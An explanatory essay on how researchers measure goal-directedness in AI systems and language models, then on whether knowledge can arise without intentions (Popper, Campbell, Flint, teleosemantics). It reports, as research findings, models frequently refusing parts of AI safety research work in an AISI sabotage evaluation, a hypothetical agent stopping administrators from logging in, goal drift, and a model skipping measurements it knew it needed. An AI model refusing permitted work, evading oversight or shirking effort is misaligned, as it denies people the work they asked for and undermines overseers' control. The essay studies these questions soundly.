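A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards getting it, because the set of model policies includes negative values of $\beta$, which describe agents that minimize the utility. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the performance was an accident, and a mouse wouldn't miss the cheese every time by accident. But someone using the score alone can't tell whether a robot is guarding the vases or smashing them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than random, though they don't do this themselves.

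They also prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high towards the intermediate state as towards the later outcome. This is because each intermediate state can be given a utility equal to the average payoff that follows from it. An agent maximising this new function behaves just like one maximising the old one, so the nearer goal predicts whatever the later goal predicts. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so investigators don't have to wait a week for evidence.

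However, the theorem applies only if the intermediate state carries all of the influence. The mouse's position alone doesn't determine whether it gets the cheese, because the cheese is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The mouse ends up on each side equally often, so it scores zero towards its own position. The theorem does apply to the mouse's position and the cheese's location taken together, and the mouse scores at least 0.19 towards that pair.

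When the theorem does apply, the score can't distinguish what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means to that end. Kenton's test can distinguish them because the experimenter cuts the link between the means and the end.

### The agent beside the cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent up an extra square. The agent gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

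One experiment made the policy noisier by replacing some of its moves with random ones. Another kept the policy optimal and made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. Both experiments measured each policy's goal-directedness towards the reward it was meant to earn and towards the best utility function that a neural network could find.

| Policy | Score towards the given reward (nats) | Score towards the best utility function found (nats) |
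|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% noise | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% noise | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% noise | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% noise | 0.003 | 0.10 |

More noise lowers both scores, as it should, but the first drop is surprisingly large. An agent that makes the best move nine times out of ten scores 2.4 for the reward it is trying to earn, against 37.8 for the optimal policy with one goal square. This is probably because the model doesn't fit random mistakes well. A policy with a high $\beta$ occasionally makes minor mistakes but almost never walks off a cliff, whereas an agent that slips at random makes disastrous mistakes as readily as harmless ones. Only a low $\beta$ can account for the disastrous mistakes, but it predicts the good moves badly.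 If so, an agent that clearly pursues a goal but sometimes slips at random can score almost as low as an aimless one.

Enlarging the goal from one square to three cuts the agent's goal-directedness score for the given reward by more than half. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well, an agent's success is weaker evidence that it was trying. They say the score falls as the task gets easier, but it rises slightly when the goal grows from three squares to four.

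The score towards the best function found stays high throughout because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as pictures of its routes show. A narrower goal of just those squares therefore explains its routes better than the official goal does. The search sometimes misses the best function. With one goal square, it found a function scoring 34.3, while the given reward scores 37.8.

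### Training a classifier to recognise goals

Another approach is to generate policies with and without goals, and train a classifier to tell them apart. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) generate policies in three ways. The first picks actions at random. The second assigns a random reward to every transition between states and finds a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The third rewards only a few transitions, so a good policy has to plan further ahead.

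They define the goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ as a ratio, for example

$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{optimal for random rewards})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random actions})}.$$

We can't calculate this directly because there are too many possible reward functions. But if a classifier is given equal numbers of policies from both groups and assigns probability $p$ to a policy having come from the first, Bayes' rule gives $G=p/(1-p)$. For example, a policy with $p=0.9$ has $G=9$.

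The score from MacDermott and colleagues is high when few policies would do as well on a particular goal as the one being measured, while the ratio is high when a policy does well on many possible reward functions. An advantage of the ratio is that nobody has to guess the goal.

Xu and Rivera first used 10,000 tiny worlds with ten states and four actions each. The most useful feature for telling optimal policies from random ones was how often the policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less. Optimal policies also tended to reach states with more exits. Xu and Rivera connect this to theoretical work showing that optimal policies often keep their options open. But in these worlds, their classifiers couldn't reliably tell policies trained on a few rewards from policies trained on many.

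They then moved to a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Their classifiers could tell the two kinds of training apart in this game, so they tried them on new policies. They expected that adding a look-ahead search would raise the taxi's rating, but it stayed about the same. They also changed 70 to 80 actions in working taxis so that the taxis got stuck in loops, and the ratings hardly moved. Finally, they swapped every action for a different one, but made sure that the taxi still stood still wherever it had before, and the ratings didn't change. The classifiers were apparently measuring something like how often the taxi stood still, which happened to differ between the two kinds of training examples.

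Xu and Rivera ran a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every token of a set of maths solutions and others on only one random token per solution. A classifier could distinguish the two groups using their internal activity, even on a second set of problems. But the copies differed in how many tokens the training objective scored, and the coin agent shows why we can't infer a model's goal from its training objective. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting quirks of the training process. The underlying problem, which they also note, is that outside toy examples nobody has a list of systems known to be goal-directed to check a classifier against.

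### Choices the investigator has to make

Naming a target avoids the taxi problem, but the target has to exclude the system's own actions. Suppose a language model chooses among 50,000 tokens and always writes the most probable one. If the target is the model's own text, it scores $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8 nats, per token, so a hundred tokens score about 1,080 nats whether they form a proof or gibberish. A target outside the text, such as whether the reader buys something, would be more informative.

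The investigator also decides what the system *could* have done. If we model the rock that happens to block a pipe as having two options, staying and rolling away, it always stays and gets the maximum score for keeping the pipe blocked. If we model it as having only one option, it scores zero, since $\ln 1=0$. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in whether we count rolling away as an option.

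A goal-directedness score also depends on the situations in which behaviour is measured. On the coin agent's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the far right" would score about equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that even policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because they may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest deliberately changing the environment and measuring behaviour afterwards, but leave this to future work.

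The calculation requires running different policies in the environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough. In large environments, the calculation may take too much computing power.

The measure requires less from the investigator than its predecessor, Kenton's algorithm for finding agents, in one respect. Kenton's algorithm requires someone to label which variables belong to the rules of the environment. In the mouse example, it finds an agent only with the labels, even though the mouse behaves the same way without them. The new measure gives the same score with or without the labels.

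### Does it depend on who is measuring?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that these choices make objective measurement impossible, because a score shows only how well the chosen model fits the system.

In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, the mouse has no opportunity to show a goal. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, its choices make no difference. The formula gives zero in both cases, provided that the model represents the mouse's lack of influence. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available in the empty grid, so every possible behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But a score of zero doesn't imply that the mouse doesn't want cheese, which makes the objection less serious.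 MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness, and an experimenter can always put some cheese in the grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want cheese, this particular cheese, or just to stop being hungry, or it may have learned only to look for something yellow. An experimenter can separate some of these possibilities, for instance by feeding the mouse first or offering it something yellow that isn't cheese. But however many tests we run, we can always add another condition to the goal that none of them has checked. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore seem right that behaviour never determines a single description of a goal. But evidence doesn't determine a single hypothesis in most of science either, and we don't usually conclude that scientific hypotheses have no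 objective content.

They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that the current formula will work for groups of agents, but a weaker reason to think there is nothing to measure. They also say that absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence.

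Some researchers have instead looked for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded. That seems too strong, because their networks only sorted data points and had no outcome in the world to steer towards. Failing to read a network's raw weights also doesn't show that its activity is unreadable. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found activity in a coding model that encodes its next sub-task. When they transplanted that activity into the model as it worked on a program in another language, the model carried out the same sub-task there.

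*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from goals to agency as a whole. It says that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to what happens. It argues that checking each of these requires first making a choice, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

For the boundary, the paper borrows the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could be part of the agent or part of its surroundings depending on what the person is doing. For the goal, it describes a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, and we could say that doing so is its goal. For adaptation, it considers a fixed policy, which responds differently to different inputs but always follows the same rule. Whether the policy adapts depends on which kind of change we count. For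 the same reason, it was unclear whether a base model adapts when someone changes its prompt.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they don't formally define a frame or give a proof. They also call the choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from our having to make them. They themselves suggest that we might select frames by how well each one predicts or explains behaviour, and if that works, some frames are better than others.

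### Useless or only relative?

A quantity that depends on a frame can still be useful. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the platform, and anyone can check both facts. Similarly, once we fix the decision, the target and the situations, everyone who does the calculation will find that the mouse scores 0.19. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds in a similar way to the worry that goals are only interpretations, arguing that a measure makes the interpretation explicit. Rajcic and Søgaard partly agree. They don't think such measures are fundamentally misguided, and they ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

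The comparison with speed is imperfect, however, because physicists have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, but there is no rule for converting scores from one goal to another. If we know only that the mouse scores zero towards its own position, we can't work out its score towards the cheese.

The reason for measuring often determines much of the frame, including the target and the options. Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI agent is trying to stop its administrators from logging in to a server. The target is whether they can log in, and the options are the commands that the agent can run. Someone else could have chosen a different target, but that matters little because this is the one the company cares about. The company should still choose it before looking at the results. An investigator who picks the target afterwards can get a high score for almost anything,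 as the language model's score of 1,080 nats for gibberish shows.

Proposed goals can also be tested in new situations, which makes the judgement less dependent on the investigator's taste. Moving the coin showed that "get the coin" was a bad description of the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a result that experiments like this can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and the agent is an optimal maximiser that generalises perfectly. Agents built from language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, so we should expect experiments on them to rule out many goals without leaving exactly one.

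More evidence also reduces some of the differences between observers. Orseau and colleagues show that if an observer considers every computable description of a system, the observer's initial bias reduces predictive accuracy by only a fixed total amount, however long the record gets. Two such observers with different starting assumptions will therefore eventually make nearly the same predictions about what the system will do next.

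Even so, observers may disagree about whether a system is an agent. An observer who counts every possible program as a device includes programs that take a goal and calculate how to pursue it. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by at most a fixed amount, so the evidence for calling it an agent can't keep growing. They suggest penalizing each description for the computing time it needs, which greatly weakens this effect. The conclusion then depends partly on how heavily the observer penalizes computing time, and watching the system for longer won't settle how large that penalty should be.

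## What do tests of language models show?

Even when an investigator has chosen a goal to test for, a language model's failures are hard to interpret. Suppose a research agent reports that a drug lowers blood pressure when it doesn't. The agent may have lacked the statistical skill to find out. It may have analysed the data correctly but mistaken an unreliable dataset for a good one. Or it may have had the skill to check the dataset but stopped too early. Only the third explanation suggests that the agent pursues its goal weakly, but the report looks the same in all three cases. Most behavioural measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, don't distinguish between these causes.

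### Building towers from blocks

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues try to distinguish a model's weak pursuit of a goal from its inability to achieve it. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", where the goal is the instruction in the prompt.

In their Information Gathering task, a model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, but the model isn't told the heights. It can measure any block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height.

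To estimate how well a model *could* do, the researchers first gave it the smaller job of finding the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, they added an error from that record to every block's true height, picked the two blocks that now looked tallest, and noted how tall the resulting tower really was. The average is what we would expect from a model that measures as well in the larger task as it did in the smaller one. The score is

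$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's actual average result, $R_0$ is the result of choosing at random, and $R_c$ is the result that its measured skills should allow.

With four blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random picking when it could gain 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring allows.

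In the Cognitive Effort task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which may require checking every possible division. In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers. The environment replaces about one action in five with a random one and sometimes adds an irrelevant extract from Wikipedia to its replies. The Combined task hides the heights again. The researchers tested the component skills of each task separately and simulated the achievable result as before.

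The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. No model reached the full score on either task that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the shortfall may be due to chance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but these two also scored very high on it because they built towers about as well as they had when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do. When they also had to choose the towers, they did no better than the other models, so their scores were lower.

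The measuring tasks matter most for questions about knowledge, because they show what a model does when it lacks information that it could easily get. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights to build a tower than when its only task was to find a height. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and went ahead without doing so, ending up with a worse arrangement than it could have built.

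But taking fewer measurements can also be sensible. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, then measured only the two that looked tallest three more times. It didn't need exact heights for the other two, and it built the best possible tower. The height of the tower is therefore better evidence than the number of measurements, and most models built shorter towers than they could have.

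Language models often do worse in long conversations, which could explain the shortfall. To check, the researchers took the Gemini models through the jobs one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length isn't the full explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash also built taller towers when it was told to "really go for it", and shorter ones when it was told that its answer didn't matter. Everitt and colleagues report that even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what its skills should allow, which is odd because it had come close to the full score.

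The test may also make some models look more goal-directed than they are. Models can measure a block as often as they like without penalty, so almost any model could find its height very precisely. In one trial of the single-block job, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings, averaged them and stopped. For that block, the average of three readings has a typical error of about 0.55 cm, and thirty readings would have reduced it to 0.17 cm. The researchers' measure of skill therefore depends partly on when the model stopped, and a model that stops too early in every task could still score 1. The researchers acknowledge that their method relies on small jobs requiring less goal-directedness than large ones.

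A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model pursues its goal weakly. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring the same block many times.

The online commentary *GDM paper* puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test is mostly saturated. If so, the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than these. The commentary also objects that the method works only when a task divides cleanly into subtasks and performance on them predicts performance on the whole task. This requirement probably rules out most research problems.

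### Right moves on a wrong map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for false beliefs inside a language model. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move across a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The prompt included the goal and a text version of the whole grid, so the model didn't have to explore.

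The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7×7 grids and 79% of the time on 15×15 grids. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. This suggests that the model chooses its moves based on where the goal is, unlike the coin agent, which had learned to go right.

Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The instruction apparently wasn't the only influence on where the model went. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

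The researchers examined how the model represented the grid by training a small neural network to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The resulting maps were correct for roughly 70% of squares. On average, they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but they showed walls less clearly.

The researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were right on the decoded map. If the model believes that the goal is one column further left than it is, for example, stepping left can be a mistake and still be a good way to pursue the goal. The share was much higher in open grids than in grids with many walls:

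| Wall density (1 = a maze without loops) | Moves right in the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Some of these matches are probably luck. There are only four moves, and in an open grid two of them are often equally good, so a random mistake on the true grid will sometimes be a right move on an inaccurate map. The model's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better overall than they fitted the decoded maps (86.9% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes), so the maps must miss some of the information the model uses. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely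 to count as right.

It is also unclear whether the model uses this map to choose its moves. When the researchers altered a single layer of the model's activity at the points where they had read the map, its choices didn't change. Its choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Even if the model uses the map, a map of the goal's location doesn't show that the model has an internal preference for reaching the goal.

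Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate beliefs from preferences without looking inside the model. They ask the model for its probabilities and its decision, then calculate which weights on the possible errors would best explain the decision. Suppose a model thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease and recommends treatment. If it is minimising expected harm, it must consider a missed case at least four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The same recommendation at 90% would tell us much less about its preferences, because treatment would then be the better choice under a much wider range of weights.

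### Do the failures point in one direction?

A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore ran models on the same tasks at least 30 times and divided their errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

They call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The goal is part of the task and is usually to be accurate, for example by choosing the correct answer or writing code that passes its tests.

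Suppose a model's code passes a test in 60% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.40. The average result is 0.6, so the squared bias is $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$. The variance is the remaining 0.24, which is 60% of the error, so the error-incoherence is 60%. If the model never passes the test, its error-incoherence is zero. With a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a high value means the model is failing at something it usually gets right.

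The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more inconsistent their errors became. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts had more inconsistent errors even though they were about as accurate. So the fact that harder questions require longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the pattern.

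Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence counts against the idea that most errors on these tasks come from a single competing goal. But inconsistent errors don't imply that a system pursues its goal weakly. An archer whose arrows land all around the bullseye is still aiming at it. Consistent errors don't imply a wrong goal either, since a model that has learned a medical myth may repeat it every time.

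The choice of tasks also matters. The researchers believe their tasks had well-specified training objectives, but they worry that bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Their method also needs tasks with a known right answer, so it is hard to apply to a hidden goal.

An agent's goal may change over a long run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, and note that a gradual shift may cause only subtle changes in behaviour. Checking the agent's work at a single point could easily miss such a shift.

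A model may also openly refuse to pursue the goal it is given. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do some of the work. A model that refuses a task may still understand it and be able to do it. It may refuse because of something else that training taught it to pursue or avoid, and a test that scores only progress towards the supplied goal can't distinguish that from a lack of effort.

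### Preferences that no prompt supplied

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested models without giving them a goal. They described two outcomes, asked which one the model would prefer, and required it to answer "A" or "B". The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used 500 outcomes and 23 models, and asked each question with the options in both orders. This measures stated preferences, which may or may not be goals in the strict sense.

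They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their model gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and predicts

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal average utilities give a probability of 50%. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76% of the time.

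Larger models fitted this description better. A preference cycle occurs when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

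Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They also used the utilities to compare lives, and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they asked the model only which state of the world was preferable. They didn't tell it that the people in the other option would die, or that its answer would decide anything, so its answers are weak evidence that it would be willing to trade lives.

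Critics also doubt that such answers are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the assumption that surveys of models' cultural values reflect the model instead of the survey's design. They found significant limitations in these surveys and called for systematic checks of their robustness.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests for a subtler inconsistency than cycles. Suppose a model picks x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time. If its answers came from one ranking plus the same kind of random noise for every outcome, it would pick x over z at least 80% of the time. All the models tested broke this rule more than such noise could explain, even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

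A model that picks x over z only 60% of the time breaks the rule without producing a cycle, so this finding is compatible with the rarity of cycles in the largest models. It may also be compatible with a single ranking as Mazeika and colleagues model it, because they allow some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others, which can produce such violations.

Numerical answers have a similar problem. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) developed statistical tests for such mismatches and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the answers. However, the answers were estimates of a person's preferences, so they don't necessarily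 show inconsistency in any preferences the model itself has.

Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't show that a model steers towards the outcomes it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven newer models do this, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

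The preferred outcomes made almost no difference. Other language models, acting as judges without seeing the incentive, chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better entries, since when the researchers added an exhortation about the importance of doing well, the judges chose the new entry over one written without it 76.8% of the time.

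The simplest explanation is that these rankings describe how the models answer questions about preferences but have little influence on how well they write. So in these writing tasks, the preferred outcomes mostly weren't goals in the strict sense.

The one exception was when winning would fund something harmful. The judges then preferred the resulting entry over one written with no stated cause only 40.5% of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. The models may have been steering away from harm, or they may have learned to react to harmful words in the prompt, since the researchers chose causes that they expected developers to have trained the models against. To tell these apart, an experimenter could keep the harmful words in the prompt but make the funding independent of who wins.

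## Can a process without intentions produce knowledge?

It is unclear whether language models intend anything, but they may not need intentions to produce knowledge. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that knowledge can exist without anyone knowing it.

Popper's main example is a series of books of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints, perhaps to 50 decimal places. The books go to libraries, where people find them too cumbersome to use, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper says that each figure still contains "objective knowledge", because someone *could* read and understand it. He compares the books to a nesting box in his garden that birds ignored for years. The box was suitable or unsuitable for nesting whether or not any bird moved in.

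He also asks us to imagine losing all our machines, along with our memory of how to make and use them. If the libraries survive and we can still learn from them, civilisation will recover after much suffering. If the libraries are destroyed too, recovery will take many millennia. Nobody's beliefs differ between the two cases, so the difference in recovery must come from the books. This seems a good argument that knowledge can be stored outside minds, though the books help only because people can still read them.

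The logarithm example is weaker evidence about intentions, because a programmer presumably intended the computer to print correct logarithms, even though nobody believed or intended any particular digit. Popper also counts false theories as objective knowledge, so his sense of the word includes even a misprinted logarithm.

### Blind variation and selection

Evolution is a better example, because no one intended the result at any stage. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who developed evolutionary epistemology, attributed gains in knowledge to "blind variation and selective retention". Such a process produces variants without foresight about which will work, eliminates those that fit badly, and preserves the rest. Campbell thought this happens in human thought as well as in evolution, since people try out ideas in imagination and drop the ones that fail.

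A simple calculation shows how much selection can do. Suppose a line of plants has 20 inherited traits, each with two versions, only one of which suits the local climate. At first, ten traits are right. In each generation one trait, picked at random, switches to its other version, and the changed plants die out if they fit the climate worse. When $k$ traits are wrong, the next switch corrects one with probability $k/20$, which takes $20/k$ generations on average. The expected time until all 20 are right is

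$$20\left(\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\cdots+1\right)\approx 59\text{ generations.}$$

Setting all 20 traits at random in one go would succeed about once in a million attempts. Real traits interact, so evolution is rarely this easy, but the plants can still end up suited to the climate without anything in the process predicting it.

Popper describes both evolution and science as a cycle in which a problem leads to a tentative solution, then the elimination of errors, and then a new problem. He thinks an eye is something like a theory, because it is built to react only to certain events. Unlike an amoeba, which dies with its mistaken "theory", a scientist can discard one and survive.

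Scientists do have intentions, and Popper says science eliminates errors through conscious criticism guided by the idea of truth. But this elimination doesn't depend on the critic's motive. An experiment that refutes a theory does so whether the experimenter wanted to find the truth or embarrass a rival.

### Why matching the world isn't enough

Selection explains how something can come to fit the world, but not which kinds of fit are knowledge. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) looked for a definition that would let us tell from physics alone whether knowledge is accumulating in part of a closed system. He wanted a method that doesn't rely on asking an AI what it knows, partly because the AI might lie. He tried several definitions and found a counterexample to each.

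The simplest account of knowledge, that it accumulates when one thing comes to resemble another, doesn't cover every case. A map comes to resemble a coastline while someone draws it, but a computer can store the same map as zeros and ones, which look nothing like the coastline.

A definition based on mutual information avoids this problem. Mutual information measures how much the state of one thing tells us about the state of another:

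$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a computer with a camera finds an object that was equally likely to be in any of eight places, and stores the location. Its memory now has 3 bits of information about where the object is. Flint points out that light from the object also hits the computer's case and changes it microscopically, so the case carries information about the location too. Light from everything else may partly scramble that imprint, but if any of it survives, the definition implies that the case has some knowledge of where the object is.

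Flint then considered defining knowledge as information in digital states, such as the contents of computer memory. On this definition, a machine that simply records everything has more knowledge than a person who forgets the details but understands what happened.

He next tried defining knowledge by its effect on action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he imagines a computer-driven go-kart that sees a right turn ahead and plans for it. If we switched it to a left turn at the last moment, the kart would do worse than if the turn had always been a left. That loss is a sign of what the kart had learned about the track. A kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do equally well either way, even if it carried a recorder full of sensor data. The test therefore distinguishes using data to plan from only storing it.

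In the counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. The map never affects any action, yet it seems wrong to deny that knowledge was accumulating on board.

One commenter replied that we count the map as knowledge because we expect people to be able to read maps. Another objected that the same is true of the go-kart's recorder, since someone could retrieve it and work out the shape of the track. The difference may be how much work the reader has to do. Both comments come close to Popper's view that a book only has to be *capable* of being understood to contain knowledge. But that requirement is easy to meet, because people can learn to read almost any physical trace.

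### What is a state supposed to match?

Correlation also doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong. Ramana and Steve, in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, note that a brain can represent Santa Claus even though Santa can't have caused anything in it. A comment on the same dialogue adds that information theory has no concept of misinformation. Before we can call a state accurate or inaccurate, we need to know what it is supposed to correspond to.

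The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others answer this by appealing to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of such theories usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, so a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking something and fail to track it.

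Millikan gives the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn others of danger. On her view, the slap means danger because diving in response has helped other beavers when there was danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Suppose that diving does a beaver 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real predator does 100. Diving is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%, so selection could preserve a signal that is wrong 95% of the time. A signal can therefore get its meaning from being useful and still be unreliable, and knowledge seems to need selection for accuracy as well.

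In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a coastline and not the other way round, even though mutual information is the same in both directions. The cartographer changes only the map to make the two match.

The cartographer probably intends the map to be accurate, but a process can select for accuracy without intending anything. It only has to keep or adjust states according to how well they match something. Intentions can even reduce accuracy. Demski distinguishes a speaker who picks words to fit the facts from a liar, who picks them for the belief they will produce in the listener. Similarly, a weather forecaster who wants to prevent panic may choose a forecast for its effect on the public, which makes it less accurate.

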